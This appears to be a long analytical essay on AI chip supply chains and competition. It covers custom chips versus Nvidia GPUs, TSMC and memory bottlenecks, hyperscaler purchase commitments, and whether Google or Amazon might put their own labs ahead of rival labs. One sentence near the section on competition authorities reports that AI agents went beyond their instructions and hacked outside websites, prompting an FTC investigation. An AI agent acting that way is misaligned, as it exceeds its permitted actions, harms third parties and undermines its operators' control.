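A chip designer can keep what it saves or pass it on to the customers who rent its chips. Google rents out its TPU v6e for $2.70 per chip-hour, which by Google's own benchmarks gives customers about four times the price-performance of an H100 on language models. If Jassy's 30% refers to AWS's prices, Amazon passes on a good part of its saving too. In that case, customers get cheaper computing power, as argument B predicts, although Amazon still owns the chips. But Trainium2 has largely sold out, so Amazon has little reason to cut its prices further.

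The savings a designer keeps will buy more computing power only if more chips are available. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues judged that the hyperscalers would have spent more if they could, but were limited by the supply of silicon. In October, according to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because capacity from outside companies was arriving late. When supply is short or late, a lower price per chip mostly leaves the buyer with more cash.

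For most of 2026, securing a place in the factory queue mattered more than getting a cheaper chip, but that may be changing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports that the spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they spend more than their businesses bring in. A cheaper chip is worth more to these companies as they approach the limits of their budgets.

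### The same factories

A company that switches from a GPU to a custom chip changes who designs its chips but still relies on most of the same manufacturers. TSMC makes the logic silicon for all the leading AI chips and packages most of them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the logic.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each stage of the supply chain. Cloud services score 1,410, below the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) scores 4,174, and advanced packaging scores 8,100, the square of TSMC's share of about 90%. Moving from Nvidia to a custom chip doesn't change the scores for HBM or packaging.

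Akimitsu also shows why concentration at these stages can do harm through both price and availability. A rise in an input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. TSMC was reportedly considering a price increase of up to 20% for its CoWoS packaging in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Packaging is 15% of component cost, so a 20% increase would add only about 3% to that cost. But a company that cannot get packaging cannot make its chip. Memory accounts for most of the cost, so both its price and its availability matter.

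The main bottleneck in AI chip production was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory for the rest of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Memory makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. Chiam and colleagues thought packaging was easing and the main limit was TSMC's 3-nanometer process (N3), because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Meta were all moving their newest chips to it at about the same time.

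In July, TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its advanced chip packaging, was still "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026) in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, which quotes the company's chief executive, C.C. Wei. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that the 3-nanometer process, its 2-nanometer successor and packaging were all still in short supply. TrendForce expects the packaging shortage to ease slightly by 2027.

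### When a custom chip adds to world supply

If every custom chip took the place of a GPU, a higher custom share would only change whose name is on the chips. A custom chip adds to the world's computing capacity in four cases:

- It takes silicon that would have gone into phones or laptops.
- It uses a packaging line that no GPU would have used.
- It gets more computing power out of the scarce input than a GPU does.
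- Its buyer's money leads a supplier to build capacity that would not otherwise exist.

In 2025, most additional custom chips probably displaced GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production that year, so a chip designer could get more wafers (the discs of silicon on which TSMC makes chips) by outbidding a phone maker. But the same four companies used over 90% of the world's packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a TPU made on those extra wafers still competed with Nvidia's GPUs for both.

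The phone chip capacity that could be moved to AI is now shrinking too. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI uses just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and will use 86% in 2027. They calculate that moving a quarter of the phone industry's N3 wafers to AI in 2026 would yield about 1.5 million more TPU v7s or 0.7 million more of Nvidia's larger Rubin GPUs, if memory and packaging were available.

Some custom chips provide more computing power than a GPU for the same amount of scarce memory. Google's Ironwood provides about 12 H100-equivalents per terabyte of HBM, while Nvidia's B300 and Amazon's Trainium3 each provide about 9. The B300 figure uses the general speed that Tom's Hardware gives for Blackwell. When memory is the limit, a terabyte that goes to Google instead of Nvidia provides about a third more computing power, while one that goes to Amazon provides about the same. Part of Google's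 lead arises because H100-equivalents don't count memory, and Nvidia puts more memory on the B300 because many inference tasks need it.

New capacity is the most promising of the four cases, but Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC must build factory space before it can install more machines. They expect TSMC to fall short of demand for about two years. During that time, any additional N3 wafers for one customer have to come from another's allocation.

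### Places in the queue

TSMC does not publish how it divides its packaging capacity, and the commonly cited split of 60% for Nvidia and 15% for Broadcom is old. It matches Morgan Stanley's July 2025 forecast for 2026, which SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) describes. That forecast assumed worldwide demand of 1 million wafers, including 595,000 for Nvidia, of which TSMC would supply about 510,000.

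TSMC has expanded a good deal since. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC, reports a target of 125,000 packaging wafers per month. If TSMC increased capacity steadily from about 70,000 a month at the end of 2025 to that level at the end of 2026, it would process nearly 1.2 million wafers in the year, and Nvidia's 595,000 would be at most about half of world capacity. Nvidia has probably also raised its orders, so its actual share could still be near 60%. Morgan Stanley now expects Nvidia's share to fall in 2027 and AMD's to rise (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

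On any of these figures, Nvidia, the merchant seller, has the largest allocation. Chen reports that Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced production and packaging. Designing its own chip gives a company a second way to get chips from TSMC, besides buying them through Nvidia, but it doesn't give the company priority there. How much capacity the company gets this way depends on how much it orders. According to Chen, Amazon recently sent more AI chip designs to TSMC, and its design unit, Annapurna, got more 3-nanometer capacity. Google, which has a larger program, still ran short of components.

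Companies that take the second route usually depend on another powerful supplier. Broadcom and Marvell together have roughly 95% of the market for helping companies design custom AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Even if they split it equally, the market would score at least 4,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Broadcom's customers include Google, Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance, and it now also helps finance some customers' chips. When packaging is scarce, Broadcom's customers may have to compete with one another for its 15% of packaging capacity, much as Nvidia's customers compete for GPUs.

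Google and Amazon are partly protected from this because each works with more than one design partner, and Amazon keeps much of the design work inside Annapurna. A newcomer that depends on Broadcom for both the design and the factory order is less protected.

### What the purchase commitments cover

Large buyers try to secure their places by ordering years ahead. In August 2026, Shilov (2026), in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, put Google's commitments at $811 billion and Apple's at $57 billion. The nearly $2 trillion total therefore includes Apple, which is not a hyperscaler, and spending on more than hardware and memory. Google's $811 billion also covers data centers, electricity and content, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet locked in $811 billion of future spending on AI infrastructure*.

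Other counts differ in what they include. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley found $1.7 trillion in purchase commitments across seven companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom. Adding a chipmaker's orders for memory to a hyperscaler's orders for finished chips can count the same memory twice. The newest total, which Stanciuc takes from Bloomberg, covers Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle and exceeds $3 trillion, with $1.3 trillion for future leases and $1.9 trillion for other orders.

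Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, compares what three of the companies counted in their filings for the end of September 2026.

| Company | Purchase commitments | What they include | Where price or volume can vary | Leases not yet begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924 billion | Production capacity, components, energy, content, open orders | Counts the maximum | $131 billion |
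| Meta | $455 billion | Outside cloud services, servers, networks, energy, consumer hardware | Counts the minimum | $356 billion |
| Amazon | $160 billion for property and equipment, $95 billion for energy, content and software | Leaves out most orders it can cancel | Counts the minimum | $165 billion |

Microsoft gives no total. Alphabet's figure in the table is almost six times Amazon's, but the companies count too differently for this to show how much more equipment Alphabet has reserved. Meta's figure also includes spending on cloud services, which run on chips that another company owns.

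Alphabet's entry is nevertheless the most relevant to A1. About $802 billion of it has more than a year to run, including supply agreements that reserve production capacity until as late as 2032. No neocloud or independent lab could make a commitment that large to a memory maker backed only by its own balance sheet. But making such a commitment does not depend on having a custom chip. Meta, whose own chip handles only part of the company's work, has also placed very large orders.

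### Whether large orders crowd out smaller buyers

A purchase commitment is usually a promise to pay on delivery, though some buyers pay in advance. Either kind of deal can expand supply. Axios reports that suppliers borrow against the commitments to build capacity before they are paid. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. A line that exists only because Google or Nvidia paid for it doesn't reduce the supply available to other buyers, at least once it is running, although its builders compete with others for equipment.

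Reserving an existing production line, unlike funding a new one, takes capacity that another company would have used. TrendForce describes AI chip companies rushing to Powertech, a smaller Taiwanese packaging firm, where other customers soon took most of the next year's capacity. Because new factories take years to build, large reservations probably leave less capacity for other chip designers in the short run, even when the same money increases supply later.

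However, most small buyers of computing power never order from TSMC. They buy or rent Nvidia's GPUs, so they rely on Nvidia to secure manufacturing capacity. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia can now pay for TSMC's most advanced capacity in advance and at scale, which for over a decade only Apple could do.

Custom chips can reduce the supply for small buyers indirectly, by using packaging that Nvidia would otherwise have used. Suppose Nvidia has packaging for 60 chips and sells 36 of them to hyperscalers such as Google, which leaves 24 for everyone else. Google then takes over the packaging for 10 chips, so Nvidia has only 50 to sell. If Google buys 10 fewer chips from Nvidia, everyone else still gets 24. If it buys as many as before, the hyperscalers still take 36 and everyone else gets 14.

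Google and Amazon kept taking as large a share of Nvidia's sales as before, which is the harmful case in the example. But the example assumes that total packaging capacity is fixed, and TSMC was expanding it rapidly. Nvidia's sales to customers outside its five largest were also growing faster than its sales to those five at the start of 2026, so small buyers as a group were getting more GPUs. They may still have got fewer than they would have without the hyperscalers' custom chips. When the SemiAnalysis team asked every neocloud it knew for a small cluster in early 2026, other customers had already reserved everything.

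### Samsung and Intel

If more manufacturers could make and package AI chips, one company's chips would be less likely to displace another's. This has gone furthest in packaging. Chiam and colleagues report that Google and Amazon have begun to use Intel's packaging method, EMIB, for TPUs and Trainium to differing degrees. A TPU packaged by Intel doesn't use TSMC's packaging capacity, so as far as packaging is concerned, it can add to the supply of AI chips instead of displacing a GPU. But it still needs silicon from TSMC and memory from one of the same three makers, and both N3 wafers and HBM are in short supply.

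Samsung could remove more of the supply constraints, since it makes advanced logic as well as HBM. It has won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, with the AI6 deal worth $16.5 billion, and has entered the supply chain for Nvidia's data center products. Chiam and colleagues still see TSMC as clearly ahead in technology, but that lead matters less to a customer that cannot get wafers from TSMC. However, the early orders have come from Tesla and Nvidia, both very large buyers. More factories will directly help smaller companies only if the largest customers don't reserve all of the output.

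## Whether chip owners put their own AI labs first

New factories take years to build, and until they open, Google and Amazon have to decide which customers get fewer chips than they want. Premise A3 is that a company with its own chips, cloud business and AI lab will put its lab and products ahead of outside customers. It may do this only because it needs the computing power. It may also want to weaken a competitor. Economists call this foreclosure, which means refusing, delaying or overpricing an input to weaken a customer that is also a rival. The outside lab gets fewer chips in both cases, but the motive matters when supply grows, because a company that was only meeting its own needs will then rent out more, while a company that forecloses won't.

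### Google's order of priorities

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said openly that Google's own AI development comes first. In July 2026, on the quarterly earnings call of Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026), an analyst asked how Google balances outside demand for TPUs against its own. Pichai replied that the first priority was "making sure we are allocating what we need to compete at the frontier" in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Over two answers, Pichai described this order:

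1. Google's own frontier AI development.
2. Google's main businesses, including Search, YouTube and Cloud.
3. Within Cloud, running Google's own models for business customers, along with products such as data analytics and cybersecurity.
4. Customers who want the chips as bare infrastructure. Google increasingly serves them by placing TPUs in other companies' data centers, which leaves more of its own capacity for its own models.

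A lab that rents TPUs to train a competitor to Gemini belongs to the last group. Pichai also said the amount Google's lab needs depends on where the frontier moves. If Anthropic trains a larger model on rented TPUs, Google's lab may need more in response, leaving fewer for Anthropic to rent next time. Constellation Research expects Google to keep rationing its chips this way for the foreseeable future (*Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*, 2026).

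But Pichai gave no quantities, and a lab can have first claim on chips without getting most of them. By Epoch AI's median estimate, Google DeepMind used only about 40% of Google's installed capacity at the end of 2025. That priority presumably applies to capacity Google has not already promised by contract. Pichai also had a reason to stress Google's commitment to its own models, since another analyst on the call had just asked whether Gemini could stay at the frontier.

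Google has also spent money to avoid turning customers away. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told the same investors that Google would rent more capacity from other companies in the third quarter, which would somewhat reduce its cloud margins. Pichai said that some very large cloud customers needed support, and that a few expensive months would pay off over a contract lasting several years. According to Techzine's *Google prioritizes AGI over cloud customers in deployment of its own AI chips*, Alphabet had just reported negative free cash flow of $5.9 billion, the first since 2004. Google's willingness to take on extra expense at such a time suggests that it was not trying to deprive its cloud customers of computing power.

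Google therefore serves itself first, which is the milder form of A3. A3 is also trivially true of Meta, which has no cloud customers. Whether Google or Amazon would go further and deliberately hold back a rival depends on what they would gain from it.

### How a supplier can profit from a rival's higher costs

The usual starting point is *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), in which the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out that a company can profit by making its rivals' inputs more expensive. It gains as soon as the rivals raise their prices or cut their output, even if none of them leaves the market. Most earlier discussion of how a large company might exclude competitors concerned predatory pricing, in which the company sells at a loss until its rivals give up. That is expensive and risky, because the losses come first and the rewards may never arrive. Raising rivals' costs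 is profitable if it raises the price the company can charge for its own product by more than it raises the company's own average cost.

Withholding chips from a competing lab would fit this description well. The lab would have to pay more for chips elsewhere or serve fewer users, while the cost of running Gemini would barely change. But Google would have to share the benefit with other labs. If Anthropic could serve fewer programmers, many of them might move to OpenAI, especially since Pichai conceded on the July call that Gemini needed to improve at coding.

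Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole's *A Primer on Foreclosure* (2007) addresses the objection to this kind of theory that a supplier controlling an essential input has no reason to exclude anyone, because it can already charge a high price. Rey and Tirole reply that the supplier may be unable to keep its promises. Suppose it sells to two competing firms under secret contracts. It wants to limit total sales to keep the final price high, but once it has sold to the first firm, it is tempted to sell extra to the second. The first firm expects this and pays less from the start.

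A standard example shows how much the temptation reduces profit. Suppose the final price is 10 − Q, where Q is the total quantity sold, and production costs nothing. A supplier that could commit to limiting its sales would sell 5 units at a price of 5 and earn 25. If it cannot, the two firms each sell 3⅓ units at a price of 3⅓, and total profit falls to about 22. If the supplier merges with one of the firms, extra sales to the other firm would hurt its own business, so it stops supplying that firm and earns the full 25.

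This motive is weak during a chip shortage. The supplier in Rey and Tirole's model could produce more than it wants to sell, but Google cannot get enough TPUs to meet demand, so it has little temptation to oversell. Google and Amazon also have competitors. Rey and Tirole show that if an outside firm can buy from a second, more expensive supplier, the first supplier can no longer shut the firm out and can only raise its costs to what the second supplier would charge. The harm a cloud owner can do to an outside lab is therefore limited by how much worse off the lab would be with another company's chips.

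### Weighing lost rent against a weaker rival

Competition authorities usually break a foreclosure claim into separate questions. The European Commission's 2008 guidelines for mergers between companies at different stages of a supply chain list three: whether the supplier can foreclose its rivals, whether it has an incentive to, and whether customers would be worse off as a result.

A chip supplier's ability to favor its own AI lab over a lab that rents its chips depends on where else the renting lab could get any capacity its contract doesn't guarantee. That ability was probably high in early 2026, when neoclouds had no spare clusters to offer.

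A cloud company's incentive to refuse computing time to a rival AI lab depends on the profits it would gain and lose. In an invented example, a cloud company rents computing time to an independent lab for $10 billion a year and earns $6 billion after subtracting electricity and other costs that would stop if the chips stood idle. It also sells its own AI models and owns 15% of the lab. If it refuses to renew the contract, the lab replaces some of the capacity elsewhere but still loses $8 billion in sales, of which $2 billion moves to the cloud company's models. Both companies earn 50% on such sales after paying the market price for computing time. The cloud company therefore gains $1 billion on its models but loses $0.6 billion through its 15% share of the lab's $4 billion in lost profit.

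| Situation, $ billions per year | Rent lost | Gain on own models | Loss on the stake | Result for the cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chips stand idle after the refusal | −6.0 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −5.6 |
| Another tenant takes the chips at the same price | 0 | +1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| The same, but only 10% of lost sales move to its models | 0 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

Refusing to sell computing power to a rival lab is very expensive for a cloud company with spare chips, but may cost it nothing if other customers are waiting. In a shortage, with equal profit margins, refusing is profitable whenever the cloud company's share of the sales the lab loses is larger than its stake in the lab.

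Cloud companies know they could reuse the chips. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon and Google about their partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. It describes one cloud company reasoning that its partner's spending commitment carried little risk because, if the partner ran out of money, the company could rent the infrastructure to others or use it internally. This option makes building for a lab less risky, but it also reduces the money a cloud company would lose by dropping one.

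Even in the second row, though, refusal is a poor way to make money. The lab loses $4 billion so that the cloud company can gain $0.4 billion. Both would do better if the lab kept its chips and paid, say, $1 billion more for them. A supplier with this much power would normally use it to get a higher price, a share of the lab's revenue or a larger stake. Refusing a well-known tenant would also alarm other customers. Google Cloud's revenue is running at more than $120 billion a year, so if its customers demanded prices half a percent lower to compensate for the risk, it would lose over $0.6 billion a year.

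Google's incentives change if its leaders expect leading in frontier AI to matter far more than a few years of cloud profits. Pichai called frontier development "the foundation for everything we do". Someone who thinks the first company to build AGI will capture most of the value from AI would willingly give up several billion dollars to slow a rival down, and the rival could not afford to pay enough to change that. People who disagree about the likelihood of foreclosure often disagree more about the value of building AGI first than about the cloud business.

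### Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors and investors

Anthropic, which rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, described the same risk in the prospectus it published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The prospectus warns that all three companies could "prioritize their own compute needs", because they need computing power for AI products that compete with Anthropic's. They could also "gain insight" into Anthropic's business and its need for computing power, and use that insight in their competitive strategies.

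A prospectus is weak evidence that any of this has happened. Companies list every serious risk their lawyers can think of, partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue. This one describes what suppliers could do, and Forlini mentions no case in which a supplier had put its own AI work ahead of Anthropic's. Still, Anthropic is spending money to depend less on these suppliers. It has begun to arrange its own data centers through partners that provide the land and power.

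Google and Amazon have supplied Anthropic with chips on a vast scale. Amazon filled much of a campus with chips for it, and Google has committed TPUs to it for years ahead. They earn a great deal from such customers. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.12 billion in the third quarter of 2026, three times as much as a year earlier and 27% of Alphabet's total, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Some of that profit comes from Gemini and would continue without outside labs, but Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, counted more than 100 significant TPU customers and named AI labs among the sources of growth.

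The suppliers' investments in Anthropic also give them a reason not to favor their own labs at its expense. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, quotes Amazon attributing a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter mainly to its nonvoting preferred stock in Anthropic. Harming Anthropic would damage one of Amazon's most valuable assets. Amazon also has less to gain from doing so, because customers who lost access to Claude would be more likely to choose OpenAI or Google. Amazon develops models too, but Epoch AI did not include its lab among the five whose computing power it estimated.

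Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company's Class N shares carry no votes and belong mainly to strategic business partners. These holders share the loss if Anthropic does badly but cannot vote to make it compete less hard, which is close to the best arrangement an outside lab can have with a supplier that invests in it.

A cloud company's stake in an AI lab gives the lab limited protection, because a supplier that owns 15% of a lab bears only 15% of its losses. Labs without such an investor get no protection and may be worse off, since a cloud company that owns part of Anthropic has a reason to favor Anthropic, as well as its own models, over a smaller competitor.

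### Reported cases of refusal and delay

There is little evidence that a cloud company has refused to rent chips to a rival. The closest case is from June 2025, when Reuters' *OpenAI turns to Google’s AI chips to power its products, source says* reported that OpenAI had begun renting TPUs through Google Cloud, its first meaningful use of chips other than Nvidia's. Reuters also cited The Information, a technology news site, where a Google Cloud employee claimed that Google was not renting its most powerful TPUs to OpenAI. Google declined to comment.

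OpenAI then played down the arrangement. A spokesperson said the company was in early testing with some TPUs and had no plans to deploy them at scale, according to a second Reuters story reproduced in *OpenAI says it has no plan to use Google's in-house chip* (climateerinvest, 2025). If Google did keep its best chips from OpenAI, it may have wanted to handicap a rival, or it may have had too few of them. Either way, the restriction probably didn't last, since OpenAI now plans to buy TPUs.

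Deliberate delay is harder for outsiders to identify than refusal, because a supplier that is short of capacity may be late with everyone's orders. The FTC report cites an October 2024 article in The Information, which said OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow in supplying servers. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, its investor and a seller of competing AI products. But Microsoft had also told investors that it was short of AI capacity, which could explain slow deliveries.

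The FTC's documents show who went without during the 2023 GPU shortage. One cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed GPUs in short bursts and couldn't commit to long contracts. According to another internal document, a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs, which encouraged hoarding. Some developers waited months for chips on the major clouds.

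This differs from the pattern A3 predicts. The large outside customers did well, and the small ones lost out because they could not promise enough money for long enough. The cloud companies were rationing Nvidia's chips, so custom chips did not contribute to this outcome. Neither the FTC's account of this shortage nor Forlini's account of the prospectus identifies a lab that a cloud company cut off to help its own models.

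### What changes when the chips are custom

A cloud company could disadvantage a rival lab in most of the same ways whichever chips it rents out. It could serve its own lab first, raise prices or quietly delay a customer's access. Google runs its own models on both TPUs and GPUs, so its priorities affect customers who rent either. A larger share of custom chips would make this favoritism worse only through something that GPUs lack.

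Unlike an Nvidia GPU, a custom chip may have only one seller. If Google turns away a lab that uses Nvidia GPUs, the lab can look for the same GPU at Oracle or CoreWeave and run the same software on it. A lab that has built everything around Trainium can get it only from Amazon. According to the FTC report, switching would mean paying to change clouds and chips at the same time. This dependence weakens as Google sells TPUs to other companies and Amazon prepares to sell Trainium.

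Google would still control the software after such sales. A compiler translates a model's code into instructions for a particular chip, and a good one can make the same chip noticeably faster. Haranas quotes Kurian describing a TPU system as hardware together with system software and compilers, all supplied by Google. If Google's engineers spend most of their time making the compiler work well for Gemini, Gemini will run more efficiently on each chip than a competing model with a different structure. This can happen without anyone intending harm, and an outside lab would find it very hard to prove intent. Nvidia also controls its own compilers, but it profits when every lab's models run well on its GPUs.

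The designer also decides what the next chip will be good at, and who gets it first. A large customer can influence that decision. According to the FTC report, Anthropic works closely with Amazon's Annapurna Labs on future generations of Trainium, and a participant in one of the partnerships estimated that joint work on chips had improved their performance for the price. But the lab has to reveal what it expects to need for its future models. One cloud company described its partnership in internal documents as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future demand for AI infrastructure.

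The FTC report gives some support to the fears in Anthropic's prospectus on this point. Cloud partners received information about labs' sales and customer numbers, and one followed weekly revenue trends. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. The report does not name the companies, and much of this information came from the partnership agreements, so the cloud partners would have received it whatever chips the labs used. Cloud partners that design chips also learn what a lab plans to do several years ahead.

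Custom chips also give their designer a reason to rent to rival labs. Each chip an outside lab rents helps pay the fixed cost of the design, and the lab's use of the chips advertises them. The FTC found that at least one cloud company saw its partnership as a way to ensure that a leading lab did not train its models solely on a competitor's chips. A cloud company that rents out Nvidia's GPUs has neither reason to keep a competing lab as a customer.

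### The cost of moving a model to another chip

A supplier can treat a lab worse if the lab would find it harder to leave. Much of a lab's code is written in general frameworks. On the July call, Alphabet said its software works directly with two common frameworks for building models, PyTorch and JAX, and with vLLM and SGLang, which run finished models for users. Pichai said this allows "workload portability across GPUs and TPUs".

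Portability in this sense means that the model will run, but making it run fast takes more work because the parts of the software that deal directly with the chip have to be rewritten. According to the FTC report, Nvidia's CUDA software works only with Nvidia's chips, and Amazon's Neuron only with Amazon's. Reuters noted in its second story on OpenAI that using new hardware at scale takes much longer than testing it and requires different software support. Even changing cloud providers can be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's Azure, and changes in its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later.

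The cost of moving limits how much a supplier can overcharge. Let K be the one-time cost of the move, including delays, B the lab's yearly bill, and T the number of years before the lab would have to rewrite its software for a new chip anyway. The lab will put up with an extra charge, as a fraction of its bill, of at most

x = K/(B·T).

If a large lab pays $2 billion a year, moving costs $300 million and T is two years, the supplier can charge up to 7.5% more than its competitors before the lab leaves. If a small lab pays $50 million a year and moving costs $30 million, the supplier can charge up to 30% more. These numbers are illustrative, but the difference between the labs is probably real, because the engineering work needed to move grows much more slowly than the bill. A small lab is therefore easier to lock into a custom chip, even though it is less of a threat to Google.

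Anthropic has already paid for most of the software it needs to switch between chip suppliers. Its prospectus says it took years of significant investment to build software that gives Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs the work that suits each chip. If Amazon raised its prices, Anthropic could move work to TPUs fairly quickly, as long as Google had some to spare. In 2026, the lack of spare chips was probably a greater obstacle to leaving a supplier than software was. Anthropic's agreements to rent Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX therefore matter more than their share of its computing power suggests. SpaceX also has a competing lab, but software written for its Nvidia GPUs works in almost any cloud.

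### What competition authorities have found

The FTC's study is the most detailed look at these relationships by any authority. In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about three partnerships, in which Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Alphabet $2.55 billion. It collected documents until September 2024 and published the staff report in January 2025.

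The partnerships required the labs to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud. Some also gave the cloud company exclusive rights or the right to be consulted on the lab's decisions. FTC staff identified three areas to watch: access to computing power and skilled people, the cost of switching suppliers, and cloud companies' access to sensitive information. Their main worry about computing power was that a cloud company might limit how much it offers to labs other than its partner. They also worried that contracts tying a partner to one cloud could keep competing clouds from growing, which would leave every lab with fewer suppliers.

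The report does not find that anyone broke the law or that any lab was harmed. FTC staff wrote that the effect on competition would depend on facts they had not gathered, such as the available substitutes and the experience of companies outside the study. The agency's leaders were divided. FTC chair Lina Khan warned that such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive startups of key inputs. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, supported only part of the report. Ferguson replaced Khan as chair a few days later.

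The study is out of date in two important respects. OpenAI no longer depends on Microsoft as its only cloud, and TPUs are no longer available only from Google. The FTC has since turned to other questions about the labs. *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026) describes an investigation into dangers to consumers from the labs' technology, after several companies disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites.

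In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the same three partnerships and closed its reviews between September 2024 and March 2025. It concluded that none met the conditions for a merger investigation, so it did not have to decide whether a cloud owner would favor its own lab. According to Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, the European Commission's general analysis of competition in generative AI, published in 2024, named access to computing power and cloud services among the potential sources of foreclosure and lock-in. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, adds that customers may be able to choose among several models that all depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier. Such an analysis identifies risks for an authority to look into but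 does not establish that any company has foreclosed a rival.

Both authorities have since paid more attention to cloud computing as a whole. In July 2025 the British authority's cloud inquiry recommended a further investigation of Amazon and Microsoft that could lead to special rules for them. In November 2025 the European Commission began examining whether the two companies' cloud services should come under the stricter obligations of its Digital Markets Act. Neither step singled out Google, which has a smaller cloud business but owns most of the world's custom AI chips.

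## Nvidia's power over who gets chips

Nvidia has less reason than Google or Amazon to put itself ahead of its customers, because it has no cloud business and nearly all its revenue comes from equipment that other companies use. It does train AI models, though, and reports having committed $29 billion to cloud capacity for them and for its self-driving software. Argument B holds only if custom chips weaken Nvidia's power to choose among its customers when chips are scarce (B1) and give outsiders a broader supply (B2).

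### Rationing a shortage

In August, finance chief Colette Kress told investors on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that customers wanted enough equipment to double Nvidia's revenue in the next fiscal year, which starts in early 2027. Nvidia had enough supply to grow only about 70%, so it could meet about 85% of demand (1.7 divided by 2). The real gap may be smaller, because customers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need. Kress expected supply to fall short until at least January 2028. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia has since raised its sales forecast for that fiscal year.

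Nvidia could close such a gap by raising prices until enough buyers dropped out. Instead, it sets prices well in advance (the increases Kress mentioned in August take effect in early 2027), so it has to decide whose orders to delay.

Nvidia does not publish how it ranks customers, but it does disclose how much it has committed to spend on supply. These commitments rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion three months later, according to Fortune (2026). They had reached $390 billion by October 2026, according to a company filing reported in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Most of this money is for memory and manufacturing. A company that wants GPUs in 2027 or 2028 is therefore asking for part of a supply that Nvidia has already reserved.

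A customer also needs a building with enough electricity. Nvidia expects the large cloud companies to arrange this themselves, but many neoclouds and labs lack the credit to do so. Nvidia helps some of them, which gives it a second way to decide who can use its chips.

It is much harder to tell who ends up with the chips. Nvidia's *Segment Information* attributes 22% of revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026 to one direct customer and 14% to another. Over the next six months, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue. But direct customers include server makers and distributors, which pass the chips on to others.

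Nvidia's breakdown of its data center revenue is more useful. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion and everyone else, including neoclouds, governments and ordinary businesses, for $47.5 billion. Even this breakdown overstates how many chips smaller companies control, because hyperscalers rent some of the capacity that neoclouds buy.

### Early access and networking

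A customer's place in the queue matters most when a new generation of chips arrives. Nvidia claims its newest system, Vera Rubin, does 30 times as much work per megawatt as the previous one. Even if the true gain is much smaller, a cloud company that gets the system two quarters early can serve many more users from the same building.

By mid-November, Nvidia was shipping Vera Rubin to CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle and Nebius, secwatch.observer reports. Nebius, a neocloud like CoreWeave, was due to be the first to receive a new Nvidia system for very fast inference. Google and Microsoft design competing chips, yet Nvidia supplied both early, so there is no sign here that it punishes customers for designing their own chips. Amazon is not on the list, but in August it agreed to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. The list gives no quantities, so Nvidia may have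 favored some companies heavily over others.

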